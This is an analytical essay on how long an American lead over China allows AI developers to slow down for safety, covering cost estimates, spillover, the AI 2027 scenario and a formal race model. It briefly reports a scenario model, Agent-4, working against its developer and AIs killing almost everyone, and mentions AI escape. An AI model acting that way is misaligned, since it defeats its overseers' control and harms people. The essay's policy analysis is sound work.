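Most safety rules cost much less than a deliberate delay. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated their cost at 1% to 2% of training costs. He started with the budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, about a thousandth of what he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delays would raise the cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

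At the illustrative rates, such testing requirements would shorten a ten-month lead by only about three days. Alexander thinks large chip sales to China could reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by about seven months. For anyone mainly worried about losing to China, chip exports therefore matter far more than testing requirements.

Alexander was writing in 2025 about disclosure and testing, so his figures are of little use for estimating how much of the lead pacing would use up. Anthropic's six-week delay could use up about 15 times as much of the lead as his 2% would. But he also argues that some safety rules could lengthen the lead, because security that keeps a dangerous AI from escaping also makes the AI harder for spies to steal. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to improve this kind of security.

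### How many months a lead allows

Suppose the leader has ten times as much effective compute as the follower and stops improving its models. At the illustrative rates, the follower catches up after 10 months. If the leader slowed to half speed instead, the follower would catch up after 20 months, and the leader would again be 10 months behind where it would have been at full speed. A lag of 10 months therefore allows 10 months of delay in total, whether the leader takes it all at once or spreads it out.

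Spillover changes this limit a great deal:

| What the follower has obtained from the leader | Longest pause before it draws level |
|---|---|
| Methods that are a year old | 15 months |
| All current methods | 10 months |
| All current methods, and a threefold gain from distillation | 5 months |
| A stolen copy of the leader's best model | None |

These figures assume that the follower's software keeps improving at the same rate during the pause. If the follower depended entirely on the leader for new methods, its software would stop improving too, and it would take 18 months to catch up with chips alone. Spillover reduces the lead that a developer can use to slow down, but a follower that relies on it also slows down when the leader does. Chinese developers do a good deal of original research, so the time they would need to catch up is probably between these two cases.

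A leader can protect its lead by withholding a model from the public, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use. This requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's pause in general releases, for example, costs it revenue, but its researchers can still use the unreleased models. Such pauses, combined with better safeguards against distillation, could give American companies some of the months they need for a slowdown.

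A leader that lets a follower catch up during a pause can regain its lead if it keeps buying chips. It will still have ten times as much compute when the pause ends, and can soon train a better model than the follower can. This is a good reason to combine a slowdown with export controls, as Amodei does. But if the pause comes close to takeoff, even a short period in second place might be irreversible.

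A cautious leader would not use up its whole lead. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead of which the United States might spend six months, or a quarter, on safety. The actual lead is shorter, since Amodei writes in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A quarter of that is between six weeks and three months. Anthropic's pretraining delay is at the low end of this range, so one or two more delays of the same length would use up the time that Amodei's example allows.

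### The two endings of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In October 2027, OpenBrain has evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model, with the Chinese project only about two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee is unwilling to risk the lead, so OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and keeps using Agent-4. Its AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read.

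Two months would not be enough for this, so in the slowdown ending the US government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, while China has about 12%. The merger therefore increases OpenBrain's compute advantage over China from less than twofold to about fourfold, which adds roughly four months to its lead at the illustrative rates and is largely why it has time to slow down.

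At this point in the scenario, AI has made OpenBrain's research about 50 times as fast, so a two-month lead allows as much research as eight years at the old human pace. That could be plenty of time to make AI safe if the AIs doing the safety research are trustworthy. If they are not, people must check the work at human speed, and two months is very little time for that.

The endings illustrate the tradeoff well, but they are not evidence that a few months would be enough, because the authors chose to have the safety work succeed in one ending and fail in the other. They also wrote that they did not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending. In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before the United States adopts serious rules at home, although AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

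### Why a closer race might be less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formally models the kind of neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

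A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − lead, so winning is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as the second value is at least as large, and this sets the most safety that the leader can afford:

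**maximum safety = lead / e**

with an upper limit of 1.

If full precautions would take 12 months and the leader is six months ahead, the lead is 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can take full precautions. It could also do so with an enmity of 1 if its lead doubled to 12 months.

In this calculation, the more China fears a successful American AI (its "enmity"), the more risk it will take to get there first, and the less the United States can slow down. Export controls increase the lead, but they may also increase the enmity. If they doubled both, the United States could put no more into safety than before.

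Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This finding may not apply to publishing loss curves or admitting outside evaluators, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Amodei and Pachocki want this information so that companies can agree on limits and check that others keep to them.

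The model also assumes that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, methods don't spread between teams, and all teams understand the risk equally well. These are strong assumptions, and the last is perhaps the least realistic, since much of the disagreement about slowing down is about the size of the risk. A team that underestimates the danger will take too few precautions even with a comfortable lead.

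Recent behavior also doesn't fit the model very closely. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down over safety in the autumn of 2026, even though they are close rivals. The commenter thinks both companies worry less about China now that distillation has become harder, which would fit the model better. Nobody has good data on whether larger leads make AI developers more careful. Anthropic asserts in its policy paper that they do, but doesn't test the claim.

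### Objections

#### Export controls could speed up China's self-reliance

Anthropic replies that China began its main programs for chip independence years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow these efforts. Alexander considers a subtler version of the objection, in which a very large American lead makes chip independence China's first priority instead of roughly its fifth. He finds it odd to keep the lead small now in order to have a larger one later.

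China's self-reliance in chips is a much more serious problem for a long slowdown than for one of a few months. If Chinese chip production grows strongly, Rhodium Group's projections for strict enforcement imply, at the illustrative rates, that China's lag will fall from 11 months in 2027 to seven in 2030. A slowdown that moved the critical period from 2027 to 2030 would shorten the US lead by four months, even if US developers had kept pace with the frontier all along.

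#### The leader could use its lead to go faster

Amodei admits "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because being ahead gives it more influence over safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence leads others to race as well, but he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

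The skeptics have some historical support. China's lag was 14 months in May 2024, longer than at any time since, and American companies did not use it to slow down. Amodei could plausibly reply that the models of the time offered little to learn from, but companies also face commercial pressure that a lead over China does not relieve. The Straits Times interprets Anthropic's choice of 14 days, when its own chief executive recommends 60 to 90, as a sign of this pressure.

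The main difficulty is that American companies as a group lead China, but each is rarely more than a few months ahead of the next. OpenAI or Google would overtake Anthropic long before a Chinese developer did. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, transformative AI might arrive hardly any later, because a rival would develop it instead. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models one day before Amodei's November essay appeared. The leading companies would have to slow down at the same time to use the national lead to delay transformative AI. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and need government support, which explains why he is asking for a law.

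#### The danger of a Chinese lead may be exaggerated

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that a country could lead on benchmarks without leading in drones, factories or cyber defense, and that a small advantage in models does not amount to military domination. Bauschard also says Amodei's September essay contradicts itself, because it treats AI as something that may escape human control when discussing safety, but as obedient to the government that built it when discussing China.

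The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control and, if they kept it, would threaten democracies militarily. But Bauschard is right that the case needs more detail, because how long a slowdown could last depends on how much harm a Chinese lead would do. If a Chinese lead of three months would do little harm, the United States could slow down by three months more than its own lead. If such a lead could be decisive, slowing down by even the full US lead would be reckless, because estimates of that lead differ by several months.

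A large American lead could also be dangerous. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Anthropic, however, thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual one. On this view, the US lead is more valuable as bargaining leverage than as time to slow down alone. A slowdown by the United States alone can last only about as long as China's lag, but if both countries slowed down, the lag would no longer limit how late transformative AI could first arrive.
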